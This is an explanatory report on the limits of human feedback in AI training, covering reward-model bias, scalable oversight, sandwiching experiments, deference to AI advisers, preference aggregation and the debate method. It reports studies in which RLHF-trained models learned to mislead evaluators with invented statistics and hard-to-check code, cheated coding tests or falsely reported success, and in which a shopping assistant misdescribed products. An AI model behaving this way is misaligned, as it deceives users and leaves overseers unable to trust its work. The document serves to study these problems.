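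Developers can instead try to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained theirs on extra pairs in which the padded or flattering answer lost. Disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is useful but far from a cure. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief:

corrected score = r − λ × A

Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common than at the start. They prove that this method changes the trained system as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often only imply.

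Removing a bias can also remove useful information. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model picked the correct solution to school maths problems 84% of the time when it was the longer option, but only 50% when it was the shorter. Correcting for length removed the bias but lowered these figures to 47% and 46%, slightly worse than chance. The same correction helped another model, which had been biased towards short solutions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if a reward model relies on several misleading cues, correcting one may lead training to exploit another.

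The remaining option is to choose better raters, but every way of choosing them has its own bias. Keeping only people who agree with the majority would remove the 40% who are right when the majority is wrong. Keeping only consistent people does not help against a bias that they apply consistently. If the inconsistent people were also more lenient about harmful content, removing them would make a system stricter even if no one intended it. Irving and Askell accept that any filter would need careful scrutiny for this reason.

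The objection is weaker when a filter tests something specific that people can check. A developer could include pairs in which the longer answer contains a known error, and see who chooses it. To test for ethical bias, the developer could show different raters the same case with the names changed. This would reveal bias in the group, but not which individuals were responsible. The test still rests on a value judgment, but one that most people share. Other cases are more contentious. Many people think they owe more to their relatives than to strangers, and would still think so after long reflection. A developer who screened them out for in-group bias would be replacing their values with the developer's own.

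## What happens when the person judging knows less than the AI system?

A rater with no relevant bias can still approve a bad answer because they cannot tell it is bad. They may lack the knowledge to judge it, judging it may take more reasoning than a person can do, or they may have too little time or attention, and these limits need different remedies.

A developer can hire people who know medicine and law to judge a malpractice question well. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that some questions span more fields than any one person has mastered, and that sufficiently advanced AI could raise questions that need deeper expertise than any human has.

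Hiring experts is not enough to design the best transit system, because there are too many possible designs to assess. Suppose a city can afford 10 of 30 proposed bus routes. There are about 30 million combinations, so a planner who assessed one every minute without a break would need 57 years. The city would also have to choose stops, timetables and fares.

Lack of time is easier to fix. A person may misjudge a claim about a long story when given three minutes to check it, but judge it correctly after reading the whole story. However, extra time makes every answer more expensive, and people do not always use it.

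### Feedback on work that people cannot assess

In her 2018 talk, Askell argued that human feedback becomes less accurate once AI systems pass human level, because their behaviour becomes too complex to judge. Her example was a system controlling many industrial robots. She could check whether one small action by one robot would have the intended result, but not whether the robots were doing a good job overall. She therefore suggested breaking large questions into parts that people can check.

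The problem can start before AI is better than people at everything. Irving and Askell expected that a system with an advantage in even a limited domain might give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human judgments might have no standard for truth other than which answer people say is best.

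*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. The researchers used two small language models (7 billion parameters each) on tasks with known answers. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading comprehension question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

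For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. Evaluators in a pilot had also relied mostly on simple tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

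| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

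The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the first training signal, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The trained reading model invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, which readers noticed. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find.

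Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the original training signal seems to be at fault. Haste alone is unlikely to explain that flaw, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit.

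The models in this experiment were small even for 2024, and the evaluators were capable but not specialists, so the error rates do not apply to current systems. But newer models still misreport their work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Neither figure measures how many people would have been fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

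Detecting the problem automatically may also be difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the model that had learned through RLHF to mislead people.

### Sandwiching

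Wen and colleagues could count the evaluators' mistakes because they already had the answers, which developers won't have when they supervise a system that knows more than they do. Methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system are called scalable oversight. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test these methods called sandwiching.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test oversight methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts check the results only at the end. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first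 attempt, so that people could eventually use it where no expert can check.

For example, a group with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3 without consulting clinicians or medical literature. The model's training data included more medical research than any clinician could read, but also debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The group would have to find a way to separate the sound research from the rest.

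Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants could chat freely with an AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions from the MMLU test, or questions about a short story of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per story question, too little time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
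| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or people without a time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, though the sample was small. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because they scored so well unaided (84% and 89%). The exclusions preserved the premise that participants lacked knowledge or skills the model could supply, but they also made it harder to see cases where the model did not help.

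Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real use. Even so, when their combined votes gave an answer the maximum 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time on the exam and 88% on the stories.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam result. They suggest that people often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model at length had exposed its mistakes, one might expect more messages on the questions participants got right.

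People can be more accurate than a model without finding a flaw in its reasoning if they use their own answers where they know them and the model's elsewhere. Suppose they know the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. They score 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 72%, which is 12 percentage points more than the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points. The gain disappears once the model correctly answers every question they know the answer to.

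The message counts are only suggestive, since people may talk longer about questions that are hard for both them and the model. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for the story questions. Participants may have checked those answers by asking the model for a quotation and looking for it in the text. That method could still work with a better model, but it requires a source people can trust and search quickly.

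### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. The two can combine when someone accepts an AI system's answer because the system is usually right, then reads later evidence as support for it.

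Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on how people judge an AI system that knows more than they do. In earlier studies of oversight, researchers often assigned an AI adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would score only 50%. In these experiments, the adviser gave the answer it had chosen itself, an arrangement known as open consultancy. It was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

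The first experiment had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants first estimated which answer was right, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which the researchers hoped would reduce confirmation bias.

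Talking to the model raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but accepting its original answer every time would have scored 75%. Participants were somewhat able to tell when the model was right. The odds they gave its original answer rose by a geometric mean of about 4.5 times when it was right and 2.2 times when it was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one question the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. But the overall score implies that participants also failed to choose the right answer on about 100 questions the model had got right.

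In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together useful information by questioning it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

People who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not, and the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. The arguments did seem to help on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs another test. The result is still promising because oversight matters most on those questions. If the model is usually right, a method that helps only when it is wrong will have little effect on the average score.

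The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields. They gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's explanation was that one version meant "cry" and the other "scream", and its suggested research questions included what each Lojban word meant exactly.

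The research guidance did not help. People who received it got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better guidance might have done more. The researchers later offered some participants $15 for each correct answer and allowed them to spend more than 20 minutes, but few used the extra time.

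In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn a bonus for being right. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so research helped them somewhat in telling wrong answers from right ones. But after 20 minutes of work per question, they were still no more accurate than if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

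Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if its conclusion was wrong. That is plausible, but a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and an unbiased reader who verified several of them might also become somewhat more confident. Randomly assigning some people to research the questions before seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

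A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. These results show that some non-experts could do much better, but the group was too small, and recruited too differently, to show that seeing the AI's answer held people back.

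GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and a current one would probably get more of these questions right. But the finding about deference concerns people, and they have more reason to defer to a more accurate model. If a model is right on 47 of 48 questions, a reviewer who always agrees with it scores 98% and misses its only error. That score doesn't measure whether the reviewer would catch a serious mistake.

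Hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer may not be enough to prevent this. A reviewer checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals may guess what it will claim and already believe it is highly competent. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that they tested only simple methods and that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

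### When approval does not show correctness

Every question in these experiments had an answer that somebody could verify. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Irving, consider tasks without such answers. They call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

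Deciding what a body of research implies is one example. Experts can agree on an answer and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence, until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on plans to have AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. Reviewers cannot safely test a dangerous system by releasing it, so they must infer its behaviour from indirect evidence. If training rewards the agents for research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

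Training on the errors reviewers find could leave mostly errors they are bad at spotting. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors. If training removes exactly those, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. At the next review they find about 9 of these 26 and miss 17. The work is much better, but reviewers now catch only about a third of its errors, down from about three quarters. It also looks cleaner than it is, because the number of detected errors has fallen from 74 to 9.

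AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For instance, an agent testing a model for deception might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. Several pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. Ten papers might all suggest that a system is safe because they rely on the same mistaken assumption. Reviewers who counted them as ten independent findings would be far too confident, as they would be if they relied on a majority vote among raters who share a bias.

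The paper makes an argument and does not measure how often such errors survive review. People make similar mistakes without AI, and scientists have often corrected them when later experiments didn't fit. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that correction may come too late if a mistaken safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous system. They expect better training for judges and more structured review to help, though probably not enough.

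To study the problem, they suggest using either tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching, or completed research whose results the model has not seen. Both approaches need someone who already knows the right answer. For a disputed question about values, researchers would first have to agree on whose judgment should count as expert.

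## When is an answer right for one case or community but wrong overall?

Some answers are accurate only for a particular community, pair of options or moment. They mislead a system that learns from them as if they applied everywhere. Hiring experts or removing bias does not prevent this, because the person answering may have made no mistake.

### How much should the trustee return?

Irving and Askell's example is the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. In the usual version, described in Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, two strangers, an investor and a trustee, each start with $10. The investor can send any part of their $10 to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much, if any, to give back.

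Suppose the investor sends $5, so the trustee receives $15. In one community, the trustee should perhaps return at least half, which is $7.50. Developers could discover this rule by asking people who had played the game how much the trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees *do* return. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* cites an average return of 37% across many experiments, which would be $5.55 here. A system that learned from behaviour would advise the trustee to keep almost $2 more than the community thinks is right.

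People's expectations of others are also an unreliable guide to the rule. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, players chose how much to pay into a shared pot. On average, they paid less than they expected others to pay, and they expected others to pay less than people ought to.

People in the same community may hold different standards. *Trust and Cheating* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2012) asked 428 students in Rome how much an investor would need to get back from a trustee to not feel cheated. Most would have felt cheated if they lost money, but about 30% wanted half of what the trustee received. If the investor sends $5 and the trustee receives $15, the two standards require returning $5 and $7.50. A system that learned the average of the two, $6.25, would leave the people who expect half feeling cheated and would return more than the others ask for.

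Standards may differ between communities too, but the evidence is mostly about behaviour. Johnson and Mislin combined 84 runs of the game from 29 countries and found that trustees returned a smaller share where incomes were more unequal. *Was Banfield right?* found that southern Italians returned less than northerners when the investor had sent more than 40% of their money. Southerners might have a different rule, or they might follow the same rule less often. Differences in how researchers ran the game also explained about 30% of the variation in Johnson and Mislin's data, so some apparent differences between countries may come from how the experiments were run.

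### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two thirds of people can prefer answer A to answer B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, even when each person's ranking is consistent. No single ranking of the three answers agrees with all three majorities. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle.

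A reward model that gives each answer one score cannot represent the cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. So A should score 0.69 above B, and B 0.69 above C, which puts A 1.39 above C. But the third majority requires C to score 0.69 above A. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, just as it would if everyone had chosen at random.

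The result is worse if annotators never compare A with C. The model then fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts from them that 80% of people prefer A to C, when the true figure is 33%.

Equal scores do not guarantee that the trained system will give the answers equally often. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that randomness in training would probably give one answer a slightly higher score. If A gained a lead of 0.2 and τ were 0.1, training would multiply its odds against each of the others by about 7.4. A system that had given each answer a third of the time would then give A 79% of the time.

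A reward model's ranking can also contradict a majority preference when there is no cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people rank three colours. Two prefer red, then green, then blue, and three prefer blue, then red, then green. When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by how many comparisons they win, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. If green had been left out, blue would have beaten red by three to two.

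Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this result counterintuitive, but there is a case for red, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Choosing between a majority's favourite and a broadly acceptable compromise is a value judgment, and developers who use the standard formula make it whether or not they intend to. The result's dependence on green is harder to defend, because adding an option that nobody ranks first changed the winner.

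How often cycles occur in practice is unclear. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can match every majority preference only if there is no cycle. They also prove that if people's rankings vary randomly in a particular way, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. Real preferences may have more structure. For example, if everyone has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Even if a cycle does occur, it would do little harm if it only involved responses that people rank near the bottom.

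Some voting methods break a cycle by comparing the sizes of the majorities. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes one that ranks an option in a cycle higher when it wins by larger margins. This method would not separate the three answers above, because each wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin.

As an alternative, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training the system to answer according to a "maximal lottery". If one answer beats every other head to head, the system always gives it. In the three-group cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. The choice then no longer depends on an accident of training, but whichever answer a user receives, two thirds of people would still prefer a particular alternative. And when a 51% majority agrees on one answer, the other 49% have no influence on the result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing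 groups in proportion to their size. This protects minorities but sometimes gives people an answer that most of them reject.

### Approval before and after the consequences

A person may approve of an answer and regret it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with an AI shopping assistant. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see the products' full details. If it falsely says that one of them has 8K resolution, the customer may be satisfied until the television arrives.

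The researchers trained one version of the assistant on judgments made right after the conversation and the customer's decision. They trained the other on judgments made after the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. A larger language model played the customers and evaluators during training and simulated the outcomes, because letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be impractical and sometimes unethical.

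Two hundred people then used one assistant or the other across ten shopping scenarios. They rated the assistant after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

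| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate satisfaction would have thought the two assistants equally good. But people who used the one trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

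Even an imperfect simulation can remove the assistant's reason to mislead. The assistant can get a higher immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it cannot change a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what it said about the product. Errors in the simulation could still teach it to give bad advice, but they would not reward false promises.

A customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution, but the consequences of advice about careers or public policy may take decades to appear. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that judging a system by its eventual effects leaves it unclear how long to wait. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People might have approved at the time, then called the system misaligned if transformers later caused severe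 harm. Großmann prefers negligence law's approach, which judges an action by what someone could have known beforehand. Feedback given in hindsight can also be unfair, because good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance.

### Whose preferences differ, and how much?

The PRISM feedback dataset shows that the model people like best depends on who is asked and what they discuss. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rate the responses. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. A model that did well on controversial topics did poorly when people could talk about anything. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings from samples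 of 100 people were noisy.

In the representative US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's top choice when it appeared alongside up to three others. Choosing one model for everyone can also raise the average rating while leaving a minority worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 randomly drawn people make that choice. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels in the US data tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher but non-white people rated lower.

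PRISM covered only English speakers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, mostly in local languages. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for example by being more traditional, more secular or balanced between the two. To someone grieving a loss, one response might mention the support of their faith and another might say that healing takes time.

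Preferences varied widely within all five countries, so a separate model for each country would still fail many of its users. The 21 language models tested varied much less. In English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the models' range. The curated responses may have brought out differences that matter less in ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently.

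The models' similarity also limits what developers can learn, because annotators can choose only from the responses they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned traditional. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons.

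Other factors sometimes matter more than culture. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected over 2,100 choices between morals for five stories, across 14 languages. Participants strongly preferred morals that belonged to the story. Their cultural background also influenced their choices, but less strongly.

### Is there a considered answer to aim at?

Reflective equilibrium, the answer people would give after ideal reflection, would solve some of these problems. A fully informed customer would not buy a television that lacked 8K resolution. But the three groups in the voting cycle could know everything relevant and still rank the answers differently, and the students in Rome might still disagree about what a trustee owes even if they knew more.

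The economist Robert Sugden questions whether the idea works even for one person. Irving and Askell quote his objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If there is no such agent, removing the errors may not reveal a set of true preferences. For example, someone offered Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets might choose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. These responses are inconsistent, but that doesn't tell us which is the mistake. The person might settle on either, depending on which argument they hear first.

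This objection is weaker when the correction is a fact than when people are weighing competing considerations and no further fact would settle the matter. For example, learning that a child has an untreated infection improves the choice between medicine and books, whatever one thinks about rational agents.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize the kind of data used. According to Großmann's summary, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences represent human values only in a limited way. The trust game illustrates a possible reason. One trustee may return half because it is fair and another because they fear retaliation, but their recorded choices would look the same. The two would probably act differently if nobody could find out what they did.

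Großmann goes further and denies that human values provide a unique, unchanging target. People disagree, their norms change, and AI systems may change those norms. For instance, spending a lot of time with AI systems might make people more willing to let them act independently. A system could then become better aligned because people had come to accept what it does. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Reflective equilibrium offers some protection, since a view that people hold only because they got used to it might not survive reflection. But if people start reflecting from values that AI has already altered, they may reach different conclusions than they otherwise would have.

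Großmann discusses a reply by Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that values conflict and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress, since people who disagree about a policy often agree on how to decide it.

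The dispute is narrower than it first appears. Großmann accepts that developers can build useful systems despite conflicting values, and that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable. Irving and Askell never expected reflection to remove every disagreement.

### Living with disagreement

If disagreement will last, a system needs to represent it. In the voting cycle, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Recording these preferences preserves more information than giving the three options equal scores. The system could then tell a real conflict from indifference and look for an action that all the groups can accept. If none exists, it could refer the question back to people, who might use methods designed to help groups reach agreement. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*,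 argues that institutions have to manage such conflicts continually, by deciding whose objectives count and letting affected communities contest the result.

Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system fall back on inaction until people decide. They argue that a system facing a possibly catastrophic decision can usually wait and gather more data. Waiting may not be the best choice, but it leaves people roughly where they would be without a powerful AI system.

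Their own counterexample is a car whose brakes have failed. The driver may not know whether to steer left or right around an obstacle, but has to choose quickly because doing nothing means hitting it. Delay is also dangerous for a patient who will die without prompt treatment. Inaction can also do harm once people depend on a system. For example, an AI that controls a power grid could cause a blackout by stopping.

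Inaction can also favour one side of a disagreement, so developers can't treat it as a neutral default. A trustee who does nothing keeps all $15, which both groups of students in Rome would consider cheating. And if people never agree, waiting for agreement favours whoever prefers things as they are. For each use, someone has to work out beforehand what happens if the system does nothing, who is worse off as a result, and what the system should do instead when there is no time to ask.

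## How does debate between AI systems draw out better human judgments?

People who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. Debate is a training method built on this idea. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game with these rules:

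1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nothing else in the game rewards truth, so the debaters learn only to win the judge's verdict.

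Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose an honest debater beats a lying one 70% of the time, and two debaters of the same kind each win half the time. A debater facing an honest opponent then wins 50% of the time by being honest and 30% by lying. Against a liar, those figures rise to 70% and 50%. Honesty is the better strategy either way, so a system trained to win should learn it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states the hypothesis more generally, saying that debate will produce true and useful answers if both debaters give the arguments that the judge finds most convincing.

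Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against a copy of itself, as AI systems have done in Go. The copies start out equally weak, and whenever one improves, the other faces a harder opponent. People could not judge every practice debate, so a model trained to predict their verdicts would decide most of them, much as a reward model stands in for raters in RLHF. After training, the system would give users only its opening answer, without a debate, because it would have learned to choose an answer it could defend.

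### The holiday debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" and two debaters called Alice and Bob. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. Alice then reminds the judge that their passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice has no further objection, so she concedes and Bali wins.

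The judge might have felt sure of the answer before hearing about the passport, and again before hearing about the expedited service. So the debate continues until one side doesn't think another statement would change the judge's mind.

In another version of the debate, from Irving and Askell, Alice objects that Bali is too hot. Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but she loses again when Bob points out that it is January.

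The judge does not need to hear both versions. If Alice is good at predicting which arguments will win, she chooses her strongest one, so its failure is evidence that her others would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. Even a novice can tell who won that game by counting the score.

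This reasoning fails if Alice overlooks a decisive objection, because the judge will never hear it. It also fails if Bob is so much stronger that he can tell lies she cannot refute, which is one reason to make the two debaters copies of the same system.

The example is also too simple to show how expert debaters would argue. A strong debater would foresee Bob's reply about the expedited service, so she wouldn't use a turn on the passport. She might answer "Bali" at the start, which would leave nothing to debate. The example better illustrates how training penalizes a weak opening answer.

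Debaters are not allowed to change their answers midway, although people often do so when they learn from each other. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she would have lost, because her original answer, Alaska, had already lost to Bali. Refuting one point is also enough to win, even if the opponent made several, whereas in competitive debating between people, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered.

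In Askell's example, a debate about which bike to buy reveals what the human judge cares about. One debater recommends a red road bike, and the other recommends a blue bike that might cost $100 less. The first points out that the red bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If the judge cares enough about the hills to pay the extra $100, nothing true about the blue bike will change their mind, and the second debater should concede. The debate records why the judge prefers the red bike, which a simple comparison would not.

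### Narrowing a disagreement to a single fact

Debaters can narrow a disagreement that looks too large for a short debate. Suppose Alice says that a list of 1,024 payments adds up to $60,000, and Bob disagrees. Alice must give separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512, and these must add up to $60,000. If her overall total is false, at least one of the two new totals is false. Bob picks one to challenge, and Alice gives totals for each half of that group. After ten halvings, a single payment remains, and the judge checks its receipt to decide who wins.

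The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt instead of 1,024. If Alice's total is right, she can give true figures throughout, and Bob can't win. Doubling the list adds only one more step, so about a million payments would take 20 steps. However, the debaters need to know the correct totals. If Bob can't tell which half is false, he may challenge the true one and lose.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below a very large number. The judge adds up pairs of figures and then checks whether one number is prime, even though doing the full count would be far beyond their ability.

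In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. For a computation of 2^20 (about a million) simple logical operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits (ones and zeros). Twenty identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. They also prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters may still have to write millions of bits, and the judge has to check the disputed step without error.

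### How far debate could extend a judge's reach

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues use these classes to estimate what debate could achieve in principle. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

In the table, q is a yes-or-no question, x and y are statements by Alice and Bob, and H is the judge's verdict.

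| Procedure | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers unaided | H(q) is "yes" | P |
| One AI system offers a proof and the judge checks it | some x makes H(q, x) "yes" | NP |
| Alice makes a statement and Bob replies | some x makes H(q, x, y) "yes" for every y | Σ₂P |
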